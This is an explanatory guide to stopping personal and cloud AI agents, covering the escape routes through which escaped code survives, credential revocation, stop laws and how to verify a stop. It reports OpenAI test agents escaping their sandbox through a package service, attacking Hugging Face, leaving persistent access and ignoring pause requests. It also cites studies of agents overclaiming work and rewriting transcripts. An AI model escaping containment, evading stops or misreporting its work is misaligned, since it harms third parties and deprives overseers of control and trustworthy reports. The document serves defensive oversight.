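| Elsewhere in the user's account | Outside processes and start-up entries | Killing the processes and removing the entries |
| In another program, as with FORCEDENTRY | Code running in that program | Ending that program or restarting the device, unless the code has arranged to start again |
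| Outside a container, with administrator rights | Other containers and altered system programs | Turning off the virtual machine around the container, if there is one, or the computer |
| On the computer hosting a virtual machine | Anything it has started there | Limits on the virtual machine's own process, or turning off the computer |
| On another company's servers | Everything there | That company, or whoever can cancel the credential |

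A network block set on the home router also keeps working after most escapes on a laptop, because even an administrator on the laptop doesn't normally control the router. That protection disappears if the router's password is saved on the laptop or the laptop can join another network.

Start-up entries and altered programs remain on the disk after the owner turns off the computer. If the code had administrator rights, erasing the disk and reinstalling the operating system is safer than relying on the computer's own tools to find every change.

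Cancelling a credential works however the code escaped, because the service at the other end enforces it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were running on servers in a laboratory test, with some of OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day.

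The test measured how well models could find and exploit security flaws. Each agent worked in a container without direct internet access, but it could install software through a package service that OpenAI ran internally and that could reach the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service, used them to get online, and turned the service into a message board where they shared discoveries. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents were on the board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

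The agents were trying to pass the test, and many were stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents looked for answers online and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. Between 11 and 13 July, they used flaws in Hugging Face's systems and login tokens that some of its users had exposed publicly to run code on 41 of its servers. They went from running code in one container to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

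The escape depended on how OpenAI had configured the sandbox as well as on flaws. OpenAI had blocked internet access but allowed the package service, which left an indirect route out. The service's credentials were also loosely configured, with many workloads sharing one. In a later attack on OpenAI's own systems, agents used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw that the servers still had.

Some outer layers held, at least for a while. One agent gained administrator rights in the virtual machine around its container, but network controls outside that machine blocked its first attempt to reach the internet. It later got past those controls through the package service. Another agent took over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud provider, but Modal said its isolation between customers held.

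### How OpenAI's stops fell short

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents, some of them before it connected them to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July:

| Date | What OpenAI did | What continued or came back |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Linked a security alert to the test, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop | Agents kept control of the package service until it failed on 4 July |
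| 5–6 July | Took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the known flaw | Agents found another flaw and were online again by 8 July |
| 19–20 July | Stopped the test runs, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, blocked the test from running again and began rebuilding servers | Other work using the same family of models |
| 23–29 July | Shut down that work, then one more version of the model that it had missed | OpenAI reports nothing further |

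An internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

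Leftover credentials caused the clearest case of a stop that did not last. On 19 July, agents in a separate run, built on a different model, found a signing key that earlier agents had left in readable storage. The key let them create new administrator logins whenever they needed them. This did not require any earlier agent to be running, so ending every earlier process would not have prevented it.

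Ending the sandboxes would also have left code running at Hugging Face. The agents had installed a small program on its servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Hugging Face had to remove the program itself, and Perez notes that the company detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. By the time OpenAI made contact, Hugging Face had replaced two of the stolen credentials. This protected Hugging Face, but the agents were still working inside OpenAI's network on 19 July.

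Even the agents had trouble stopping one another. They sometimes posted messages asking others to wait while one of them finished a step. Some agents waited, but one later complained that a group getting in its way had "ignored our pause requests."

### What carries over to a laptop

The incident doesn't show how often agents on laptops escape, because the conditions were so different. The agents' task was to break into software, some had far more time to reason than OpenAI's products allow, and hundreds could pool their work through one shared service. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, but with reduced safeguards.

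Those safeguards seem to matter a lot. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, using Codex's normal harness and instructions could cut the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task to under 1% of its level in the research set-up. This figure is relative, so it doesn't give the chance that a particular agent will misbehave, and it was measured by the company that makes the product. The reduction also depends partly on the model following instructions, which an owner can't enforce.

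The routes the agents used have equivalents on a laptop. An agent without direct internet access may still reach the network through a package installer, a browser or an MCP server. It may find old tokens in configuration files, and a laptop that is missing updates may have publicly known kernel flaws. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Someone who runs an open-source model at home has to supply the safeguards as well.

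A laptop's owner is less likely than OpenAI to notice an escape. OpenAI had security staff and automated monitoring, but it found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face break-in only on 20 July, a week after the break-in, while investigating an alert about other activity. An owner who does notice, though, usually has only one machine to deal with, and can turn it off and cancel the agent's credentials from another device within minutes. OpenAI took ten days to find and shut down every version of the model.

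## How stopping differs between local and cloud-hosted agents

Switching off a laptop stops an agent whose harness runs on it, but not one whose harness runs in a provider's data centre. Before choosing how to stop an agent, its owner therefore needs to know where the harness and the model run. The three arrangements compare as follows:

| Stop condition | Local harness, remote model | Local harness, local model | Cloud-hosted agent |
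|---|---|---|---|
| No new action begins | The owner kills the harness | The owner kills the harness | The provider stops the harness, usually because the user asked |
| Running work ends | The owner ends the processes on the device | The owner ends the processes on the device | The provider ends the processes on its machines |
| Nothing restarts | The owner disables start-up entries and schedules on the device | The owner disables start-up entries and schedules on the device | The user deletes schedules in their account, and the provider's software has to respect that |
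| The agent's access has lapsed | The owner withdraws permissions on the device and revokes credentials at each service | The owner withdraws permissions on the device and revokes credentials at each service | The user revokes credentials at each service |

The owner of a local agent can meet the first three conditions personally, while the user of a cloud-hosted agent depends on the agent's provider for them. The fourth condition is similar in all three arrangements, because the mail provider's servers accept or refuse a credential no matter where the agent runs.

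### A local harness with a remote model

Suppose the mailbox agent runs on a laptop and its remote model has just returned three tool calls: archive 100 newsletters, archive another 100, and decline an invitation. If the model's provider cuts the agent off at that moment, the harness still has all three calls and can carry them out. The harness gets an error only when it contacts the model again.

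The owner can achieve the same effect without waiting for the provider. A harness often identifies itself to the provider with an API key, and the owner can use a phone to delete that key. This is useful if the laptop is at home and not responding. But a harness with a second model configured may switch to it.

Cutting the network also separates the harness from the mailbox, but the mail provider will still complete any request it has already received. Some mail programs store changes made offline and send them when the connection returns, so a refusal could be waiting in the outbox. The harness may also keep retrying the model and resume its work once it connects. It is therefore safer to kill the harness and check the outbox before reconnecting.

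### A local harness with a local model

If both the agent and its model run on the user's laptop, no provider can stop the agent by cutting off its access to the model. The developer can remove the model from its website, but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded it.

Disconnecting a laptop from the internet stops an agent running on it from reaching the owner's online mailbox, but not the files on the disk. It can also make the agent harder to stop if the owner is away from home and planned to kill it over a remote connection.

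A local model often runs in a background program separate from the harness. Killing only that program stops new output from reaching the harness, but the harness can still carry out the calls it has already received, much as it can after a provider's cut-off. Killing only the harness leaves the model in memory, where it uses resources but does nothing to the mailbox.

In return, the owner controls the whole arrangement. Holding down the power button ends the harness, the model and every script at once.

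### A cloud-hosted agent

Closing the laptop or force-stopping the phone app does not affect a cloud-hosted agent, so the main control is the provider's stop button, which sends a message to the provider's servers.

The provider may then pass the message to the harness, which makes the button a stop request, or shut down the virtual machine running the agent, which would be an enforced stop. The user usually can't tell which happened. They have no process list to check, so they rely on the provider's report that the agent has stopped. In Khan's tests of agent frameworks, actions took effect after a confirmed cancellation, which is a reason not to treat that report as proof.

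Providers publish little about these controls. Perez cites a 2025 review of thirty deployed agents, which found that most developers disclosed almost nothing about oversight or stop features.

A remote stop command also has to come from the right person, because an agent that obeys anyone who asks it to stop is easy to sabotage. In one case that Perez describes, a stranger changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent then followed the stranger's instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator privileges.

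Cloud hosting has advantages because the provider can end a virtual machine and everything in it, and may notice a problem before the user does. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI changed its procedures after the Hugging Face incident so that an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI believes this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

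An agent can delete a lot of mail in thirty minutes. Yue's was deleting mail throughout the three minutes in which she tried to stop it. Monitors also miss things. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight every time. These attacks were designed for the test, so the results don't give a detection rate for everyday mistakes. But an agent that archives the wrong newsletters looks much like one that archives the right ones, so the user will probably be the first to notice the mistake.

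### Perez's six sites

Perez, a law professor, identifies six places where someone can interrupt a running agent. In the October 2026 version of his article, he explains who typically controls each one and why a stop there is incomplete. He uses "program" to mean roughly the harness and its connections to tools, and "deployer" to mean whoever puts the agent to use.

| Site | Who typically controls it | What a stop there does | What it misses |
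|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | Ends new output | Instructions the program already has |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | Cuts off a tool | Retries, other tools and other routes |
| The program's server | Deployer or cloud operator | Shuts down the program | A fresh copy started elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | Ends the model's replies | The program, which keeps running with its pending tool calls |
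| The computing hardware | Chip maker or regulator | Withholds processors | Chips already in use, since export controls cover only their acquisition |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Turns off the equipment | External effects, and possibly the logs, which a power cut can damage |

If an agent runs entirely on one laptop, the owner can turn off the program, the model and the hardware together. If the program runs on the laptop but uses a remote model, the owner controls the laptop, and the provider controls the model and its servers. The user of a cloud-hosted agent controls none of the machines it runs on, but may still be able to revoke the credentials it uses to reach other services.

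Stopping an agent at any of these sites does not reverse its external effects, a limitation Perez calls the "blind spot of stop". He also acknowledges that the list is incomplete. Another possible site is the shared message board that the agents used to coordinate in the Hugging Face incident. Closing it might have disrupted the group without stopping any individual agent.

One proposal for the hardware site, made in 2024 by the think tank Center for a New American Security, is a chip that works only while it has valid authorisation. Perez points out that this reverses the usual default, because the chip stops unless someone renews its authorisation. The proposal concerns advanced processors in data centres, but many online accounts already use credentials that expire unless renewed.

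### Why a token can outlast the device

Most services accept a token from any computer that presents it, so a copy held by an online helper or a thief keeps working while the laptop is off.

Many services issue tokens through a standard called OAuth. The user approves the agent once on the service's own page, and the service records this approval as a grant. It then typically issues an access token and a refresh token. The agent sends the access token with each request, and this token often expires after about an hour. The refresh token lasts much longer and lets the agent get new access tokens without asking the user again.

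The user revokes the grant by removing the agent from the list of connected apps in their account at the service. The service should then refuse the refresh token, so the agent can't get new access tokens. The current access token may keep working for a while, depending on how the service checks it. Some services look up each token in their records and can refuse a revoked one immediately. Others check only that the token is genuine and hasn't expired, which is faster but means a revoked token works until it expires.

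Letting the access token expire without revoking the grant does not stop an agent that also has the refresh token, because the agent can use the refresh token to obtain another access token.

API keys and app passwords often don't expire, so they work until someone deletes them. An agent that works through a logged-in browser uses the browser's session, which the user can usually end by signing out of all devices. Changing the account's password cancels existing tokens at some services but not others, so the list of connected apps is also worth checking.

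### An illustration with a 60-minute token

In a hypothetical example, a mail service issues a refresh token and a 60-minute access token at 9:30. The agent passes both to an online helper, which starts archiving newsletters. At 9:50, the owner notices and switches off the laptop. At 9:55, the owner might revoke the grant from a phone.

| Time | Owner doesn't revoke the grant | Owner revokes it, and the service looks up each token | Owner revokes it, and the service checks only that the token is genuine and unexpired |
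|---|---|---|---|
| 9:50 | The helper carries on | The helper carries on | The helper carries on |
| 9:55 | The helper carries on | The service refuses the next request | The helper carries on |
| 10:30 | The helper obtains a new token | The service still refuses | The token expires, and the service refuses to issue another |
| 11:30 | The helper obtains another | The service still refuses | The service still refuses |

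If the helper archives one newsletter every ten seconds, it can archive 210 in the 35 minutes between 9:55 and 10:30. An owner who sees the archiving continue after revoking the grant can look for a way to end all sessions or suspend the account. If the helper had received only the access token, it would have lost access at 10:30 even if the owner had not revoked the grant.

Revocation doesn't require the agent's cooperation, so it counts as an enforced stop of the agent's access to that service.

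Some companies can stop agents centrally. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft promises that the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but a product of this kind can block only the credentials it controls. It might not be able to block a key that an employee has pasted into a script.

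### Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models from every customer at once. It had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a government order that arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June required the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

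The order didn't cover American customers. But Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, as Perez explains, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Its other models remained available.

The government believed someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic argued that this did not justify a recall, because the method was narrow and other public models could find the same software flaws. The company restored access in stages, ending with Fable 5's worldwide return on 1 July, after it trained a new filter to block the method.

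The withdrawal took effect without any customer having to install anything or agree to it, and an agent on a laptop would have lost the model just as a cloud-hosted one did. It also affected people the order didn't cover, because the provider couldn't separate them from those it did.

But it would have been an incomplete way to stop an individual agent. Any script that a local harness had already started would have kept running. The owner, or a harness with a fallback configured, could have switched to another model within seconds. A harness that was still running on 1 July, or had a job scheduled for that day, could have resumed work without its owner doing anything.

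### What laws require

The June order was an export-control measure, and the United States had no law specifically about stopping AI systems. Few places do. Perez surveyed forty AI-governance instruments, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies, and found binding stop requirements in seven:

| Law | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Human overseers must be able to interrupt a high-risk system, and deployers must suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Authorities can have systems or models withdrawn from the market. |
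| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of a central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. |
| South Korea's Framework Act on AI | The science and ICT minister can order a company to end a violation of its safety duties. |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system. State agencies can also require its suspension or recall. |
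| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Providers must stop generating and transmitting illegal content, and regulators can suspend a service. |
| China's 2026 measures on human-like AI services | Providers must limit or stop a service that faces a major security threat, and regulators can order it to stop. |
| California's AI Transparency Act | A provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. |

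Only the EU law, the Vietnamese law and the first of the South Korean laws target a running system. The others mainly provide for suspending a service or someone's use of it. No instrument provides for a halt at several of Perez's six sites at once, and none in force covers the servers a deployment runs on, the computing hardware or the power supply.

The survey doesn't cover every country, and Perez left out measures that affect a single user. One of those is in China's 2026 measures, which require a human-like AI service to stop promptly when a user asks to exit. This may be the closest any of these laws comes to a personal right to stop, but leaving a conversation with a chatbot companion is much simpler than ending an agent's background work.

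Personal agents may more often lack a technical means of being stopped than someone with the legal authority to stop them. Perez also used two language models to classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, and checked some of the results himself. In 632 incidents, a stop was possible in principle but absent. Most of those lacked legal authority, but among the 35 that involved highly autonomous systems, 30 lacked the technical means to stop. The group is small and includes vehicles and robots, so it is weak evidence about software on a laptop.

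### Whether the EU's stop button covers a personal assistant

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a halt in a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state, and no public authority can use the stop procedure itself.

A general personal assistant probably falls outside this rule. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, a system can become high-risk either by being part of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, such as a medical device, or by having a use on the Act's list, such as employment, education or biometrics. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, adds that the classification depends on the purpose the provider gives in its instructions, technical documents and promotional material. Both firms were summarising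 the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

An agent sold to sort newsletters and answer invitations wouldn't normally meet either test. One sold to rank job applicants probably would, even if it ran on the same harness and model. A company that adapts a general assistant to rank applicants can take on the provider's duties. Someone who uses an assistant for private purposes isn't a deployer under the Act, so the duty to suspend a risky system doesn't apply to them.

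The requirement has not yet taken effect, even for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Perez still counts the EU among his seven because he includes laws that have passed but don't yet apply.

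### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

US Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut off those systems.

The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario". According to Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, this means that a model has carried out a risky action its developer didn't intend.

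According to Perez, a developer would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, block a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Being able to block one account could make a stop much narrower than the June withdrawal. The developer could ask the department to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but would have to comply in the meantime. It would also have to preserve the model and its operating records, which would help investigators work out what had happened.

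The bill's orders would go to the developer, not to the companies that run the servers or supply the chips. An order could cut off a remote model or the developer's own cloud-hosted agents, but it would do little about a model that someone had already downloaded or a script running on a laptop. Because the bill would create a government power for emergencies, it wouldn't give individual users a way to stop an agent.

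When Perez updated his article in early October, the bill had one cosponsor and was with a House subcommittee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

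## Checking that the agent has stopped

Someone who tries to stop an agent still has to check whether it has stopped. The agent's last message and its answer when asked are not good evidence, though they are the easiest to get.

### Why the agent's own report is weak evidence

The model writes the agent's final message, which can differ from what the agent did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) compared twelve models' final reports on file-review jobs with the files each agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though a file counted as read if the agent had seen a single distinctive line from it. In 80.4% of those runs, the report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files.

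The problem also occurs in everyday use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real coding sessions and found that 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Of 339 claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, 69.3% had overstated success, for example by saying that a repair worked. Neither study measured how often agents wrongly report that they have stopped, but "the task has ended" is a similar kind of claim.

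The transcript, which is the harness's record of the conversation and tool calls, is more useful because it lists specific commands. But it is usually a file that the account running the agent can change. Li and colleagues tested three command-line agents in the mode that skips approval prompts and found that Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their transcripts. Gemini CLI refused, but only because a filter blocked that form of command, and nothing protected the file itself. When the researchers added a correctly formatted false record to a saved session and resumed it, all three products loaded the record as if the user had written it.

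These tests show that an agent can falsify its transcript, not that agents tend to do so. The transcript is probably accurate if the agent has merely misunderstood its owner, but if it may be following an attacker's instructions, the owner needs records that the agent couldn't edit. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating incidents that involve several agents, lists as its first requirement that the system capture evidence "outside the agents' sphere of influence".

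### Evidence from the operating system and remote services

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Process list | The harness, scripts and helpers running now | Programs that start and end between two looks, and anything on another machine |
| Open connections | Which programs are communicating, and with which addresses | An agent that is waiting or working offline, or one that uses a shared browser |
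| Start-up entries and schedules | What could start the agent again | Timers inside the harness, and schedules in a cloud account |
| System logs | Services starting, stopping and crashing | Most changes to individual files, and entries that an administrator has deleted |
| Sign-in records at remote services | Access to the account from any computer | Later actions by an agent that had already signed in |

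The process list is the best place to start, but checking it once isn't enough. Li and colleagues sampled it repeatedly during one experiment and still missed one of fifteen short-lived helper processes. They also advise searching for a distinctive part of the command line rather than picking the newest process, which may be something else the agent has just started.

Combining several kinds of evidence makes it easier to tell whether an agent is still running. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a program that finds unapproved agents on company computers from information Windows already keeps, including its lists of processes, connections and recently contacted sites. Each signal is ambiguous alone. For example, a connection to a model provider might come from a browser tab, but if it comes from a background process whose folder contains agent settings, that process is much more likely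 to be an agent.

### A check for each stop condition

The owner should watch for longer than the longest delay after which the agent could act again, which can be a long time. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes tests of Crewroom, a desktop harness that Joshi built. If the model's provider stops responding, Crewroom is designed to keep trying for about ten minutes when a person is present, and for an hour or more when nobody is. In one test with a provider that did not respond, Crewroom displayed nothing for the first 300 seconds and was still running after 1,000. An agent that has shown no activity for five minutes may therefore still be waiting for a response.

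The times below are rules of thumb based on delays of this kind.

| Stop condition | Check | Pass | Fail | How long to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new action begins | Look for the harness's process, and watch the affected folder or account | The harness has gone and nothing else changes | Another message moves | One minute if the harness has ended; otherwise ten minutes, or over an hour for unattended work |
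| Running work ends | List processes by command, start time and processor use, or read "populated" for the agent's Linux control group | No program the agent started remains, or the field reads 0 | A script is still running, even under a new parent | Several looks over one minute |
| Nothing restarts | Inspect start-up entries and schedules, then restart the computer once | Every entry is off, and no agent process appears after login | The agent returns with a new process number | One minute for service restarts, and 35 minutes if the agent wakes every half hour |
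| The agent's access has lapsed | Look at connected apps and recent activity from another device | The service refuses the old credential and lists no later activity | The old credential works, or new activity appears | The lifetime of the access token, often an hour |

Waiting can't rule out a job that runs once a month, so the owner also has to read the schedules. An agent may not always store the same request in the same place. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, asked OpenClaw to set a reminder. Sometimes it created a scheduled job, and sometimes it added a line to HEARTBEAT.md, a file of tasks that the agent reviews periodically. Someone who checked only the scheduled jobs could miss the reminder.

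A check can also pass too early, before something the agent scheduled has run. Suppose the owner kills the mailbox agent at 10:00, cancels its token, and finds no leftover processes at 10:01. At 10:30, a script that the agent had scheduled starts, and the mail provider refuses its request. The agent has lost access to the mailbox, but its script could still change files on the laptop.

### What harness developers can test

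Joshi also lists what should happen inside a harness after a stop, with a way to test each requirement. In the tests, a script stands in for the model so that the tester can control the timing. The tester presses stop at different moments: before a request goes out, while a reply is arriving, while a tool is running, while an approval request is open, during a slow clean-up program, and while the harness is waiting to retry. Joshi repeated the approval and clean-up cases thirty times because some faults appear only when two events happen at almost the same time.

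| What should happen after a stop | Status in Crewroom |
|---|---|
| No tool or model request starts | Tested |
| Open approval requests close, so a late "Allow" does nothing | Tested |
| Helper agents stop, with a record of who stopped them | Tested |
| The model later receives a true account of what happened | Open, because a run showed it to be false |
| The program runs its clean-up steps and exits with the right status code | Open, because a run showed it to be false |

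"Tested" means that Joshi's recorded tests passed, not that the requirement always holds. One stop test failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi found no cause.

The two open requirements failed in the same experiment. In each of three runs, Joshi pressed Ctrl-C four seconds into a 30-second command. Crewroom immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end. Crewroom waited for it and then exited with a success code. In a separate run, Crewroom reported that a command had timed out after 3 seconds, although the command kept running and finished.

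A hard kill worked better. In all three runs where Joshi killed the harness this way during a 30-second command, the command ended with it. When the model resumed, it received a message that the command's outcome was unknown. This may not carry over to other harnesses, since killing a parent process doesn't generally end its children. Even in Crewroom, in 15 of 88 runs, processes that tools had started were still running one second after the harness exited. Joshi didn't measure how much longer they lasted.

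A false record can cause harm when the agent resumes. If the harness records a sent email as aborted, the model may send it again. If the harness records a closed approval request as a refusal, the model may conclude that the owner rejected the action.

Joshi tested and scored a private program without a second assessor, and hasn't published the test scripts. The failures are still useful evidence of what can go wrong even when the developer has thought carefully about stopping. The tests that passed provide little information about other products.

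### How delay becomes damage

If an agent works at a steady rate, the damage before a stop is roughly:

actions = actions per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to an effective stop)

Suppose a mailbox agent deletes two messages per second. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

| How the owner stops it | Seconds from noticing to an effective stop | Messages deleted in that time | Total if noticing took 60 seconds |
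|---|---|---|---|
| A stop button that works at once | 3 | 6 | 126 |
| A stop button, but the current command runs for another 26 seconds | 29 | 58 | 178 |
| Logging in remotely and killing the agent | 60 | 120 | 240 |
| Walking to the computer and killing the agent | 180 | 360 | 480 |

With a working stop button, the agent makes 120 of its 126 deletions before the owner notices anything, so an alert after the first twenty would help far more than a faster button.

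Trying a weak method first also takes time. If the owner presses the button, waits 30 seconds to see whether it has worked, and then walks to the computer, the agent stops after 213 seconds and another 426 deletions. At this rate, Yue's agent would have deleted 360 messages in the three minutes she spent texting it. It helps to decide beforehand how long to wait before switching to a stronger method.

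Slowing the agent down reduces the damage from every kind of delay. If it could delete only one message every ten seconds, the owner would lose 24 messages instead of 480 with the slowest method in the table. The formula doesn't apply to actions that affect everything at once, such as emptying a folder. For those, the owner needs to set up a limit or an approval step in advance.

### Rehearsing a stop on harmless data

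A rehearsal replaces the illustrative numbers with measured ones. The owner can make a folder of 500 worthless text files and run the agent under a test account with no access to real mail or documents. The agent's task should be slow and easy to count, such as moving one file per second and adding a numbered line to a log each time. To make the test more demanding, the owner can also ask for:

- a background command that adds a line to a second log every second
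- a scheduled job due in ten minutes
- an action that needs approval, which the owner leaves unanswered

Before pressing stop, the owner should check that both logs are growing, because a stop test can pass misleadingly if the agent wasn't doing anything. Li and colleagues describe a similar false result, in which a test for leftover data passed because the agent had never fetched any.

The owner should record:

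- the versions of the agent and operating system, the model and the permission mode
- when they pressed stop, and the time of the last line in each log
- which processes remained after one second, ten seconds and one minute
- whether the scheduled job ran, and whether approving the old request still had an effect
- what the agent reported about the interrupted work when it resumed

The rehearsal is worth repeating at different moments and after major updates. Even five clean stops in a row are too few to rule out frequent failures. At least one rehearsal should use a long conversation and many files, because a small test may not trigger the problems of a real job. The owner should also try the remote login before an emergency, because it may need a password stored on the other computer.

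### What to preserve before powering off

If the agent is still causing harm, stopping it matters more than collecting evidence. Otherwise, spending a few minutes copying evidence before powering off the device can prevent a lot of guesswork later. Powering off erases the process list, open connections and contents of memory, and it may also clear temporary files. On Linux and macOS, pausing the agent's processes first stops them from acting and keeps this information available.

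A reasonable order is:

1. Save or photograph the process list, including parents, start times and full commands, and then the open connections.
2. Copy the agent's folder and its logs to an external drive.
3. Export the system logs for the period.
4. Save the activity records of remote services from another device.
5. Write down what the owner did and when, so that nobody later mistakes those actions for the agent's.

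Restarting the agent can also destroy evidence. Gruber and Hilgert examined a February 2026 version of OpenClaw on Linux. OpenClaw kept transcripts, scheduled jobs and credentials in a hidden folder called .openclaw in the user's home folder, but wrote its runtime logs to a temporary folder. Whenever its logging started, it deleted logs more than 24 hours old. Someone who reopened OpenClaw two days after an incident could have erased the logs of it. OpenClaw's list of helper agents could also lose entries after about an hour, although the helpers' transcripts often remained. When a user deleted a conversation, OpenClaw only renamed the transcript, so an investigator could still recover it.

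Keeping both the logs and the transcripts makes it possible to compare them. Gruber and Hilgert note that a tool call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript can be a sign of tampering. A match is weaker evidence that nothing was altered, because an agent that can edit one file may be able to edit the other.

The copies need protection because they can include working credentials and private documents. In Li and colleagues' tests, web pages the agents had fetched remained in the transcript after the task in all 15 runs. This can help an investigator find a page with planted instructions, but it also means the owner shouldn't post a transcript publicly when asking for help.

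### Listing and repairing external effects

The transcript is a good starting point for listing what the agent changed. In OpenClaw, it records each tool call with its result, including the tool's name, its inputs, the time and whether it reported an error. Scheduled jobs and helper agents can have separate records, so the owner should search those too.

A record of success doesn't prove that the change happened as described. *AgentSWE* (2026) examined agents that other coding agents had modified, and checked the modified agents' claims against logs, saved state and output files. In 13 of 33 runs, that evidence contradicted at least one claim. The paper also notes that a completed entry in a log doesn't show that the files ended up in the right state. One tool call can also have hundreds of effects, for example when it runs a script that archives 300 newsletters. The owner therefore has to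 compare the record with the mailbox itself.

For the mailbox agent, the result might look like this:

| Effect | Where to confirm it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 40 newsletters archived | The archive folder | Move them back |
| 12 other messages deleted | The deleted-items folder | Restore them before the provider removes them permanently |
| Two invitations declined | The sent folder and calendar | Write to the organisers |
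| A rule that forwards new mail | The mail account's settings | Delete the rule, and treat the forwarded mail as disclosed |

The owner should remove the forwarding rule first, because the mail provider will keep applying it after every part of the agent has stopped. Shared links, delayed messages and recurring payments can continue in the same way. After those, the owner should deal with anything that has a deadline, such as deleted mail or a payment that a bank can still cancel. Moving newsletters back can wait. Restoring a few items first and checking the result is safer, since a bulk restore could also bring back mail the owner deleted on purpose.

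If a crash or kill leaves it unclear whether an action went through, the owner should check with the service before repeating it. Otherwise, an organiser could receive two refusals, or a shop could receive two orders.

Li and colleagues found that in all three products they tested, text an agent saved in its memory files became part of the model's instructions in the next session. Deleting the memory file left a copy of the text in the old transcript. An owner who wants to use the agent again should therefore remove any suspicious text from the memory files and start a new conversation instead of resuming the old one.
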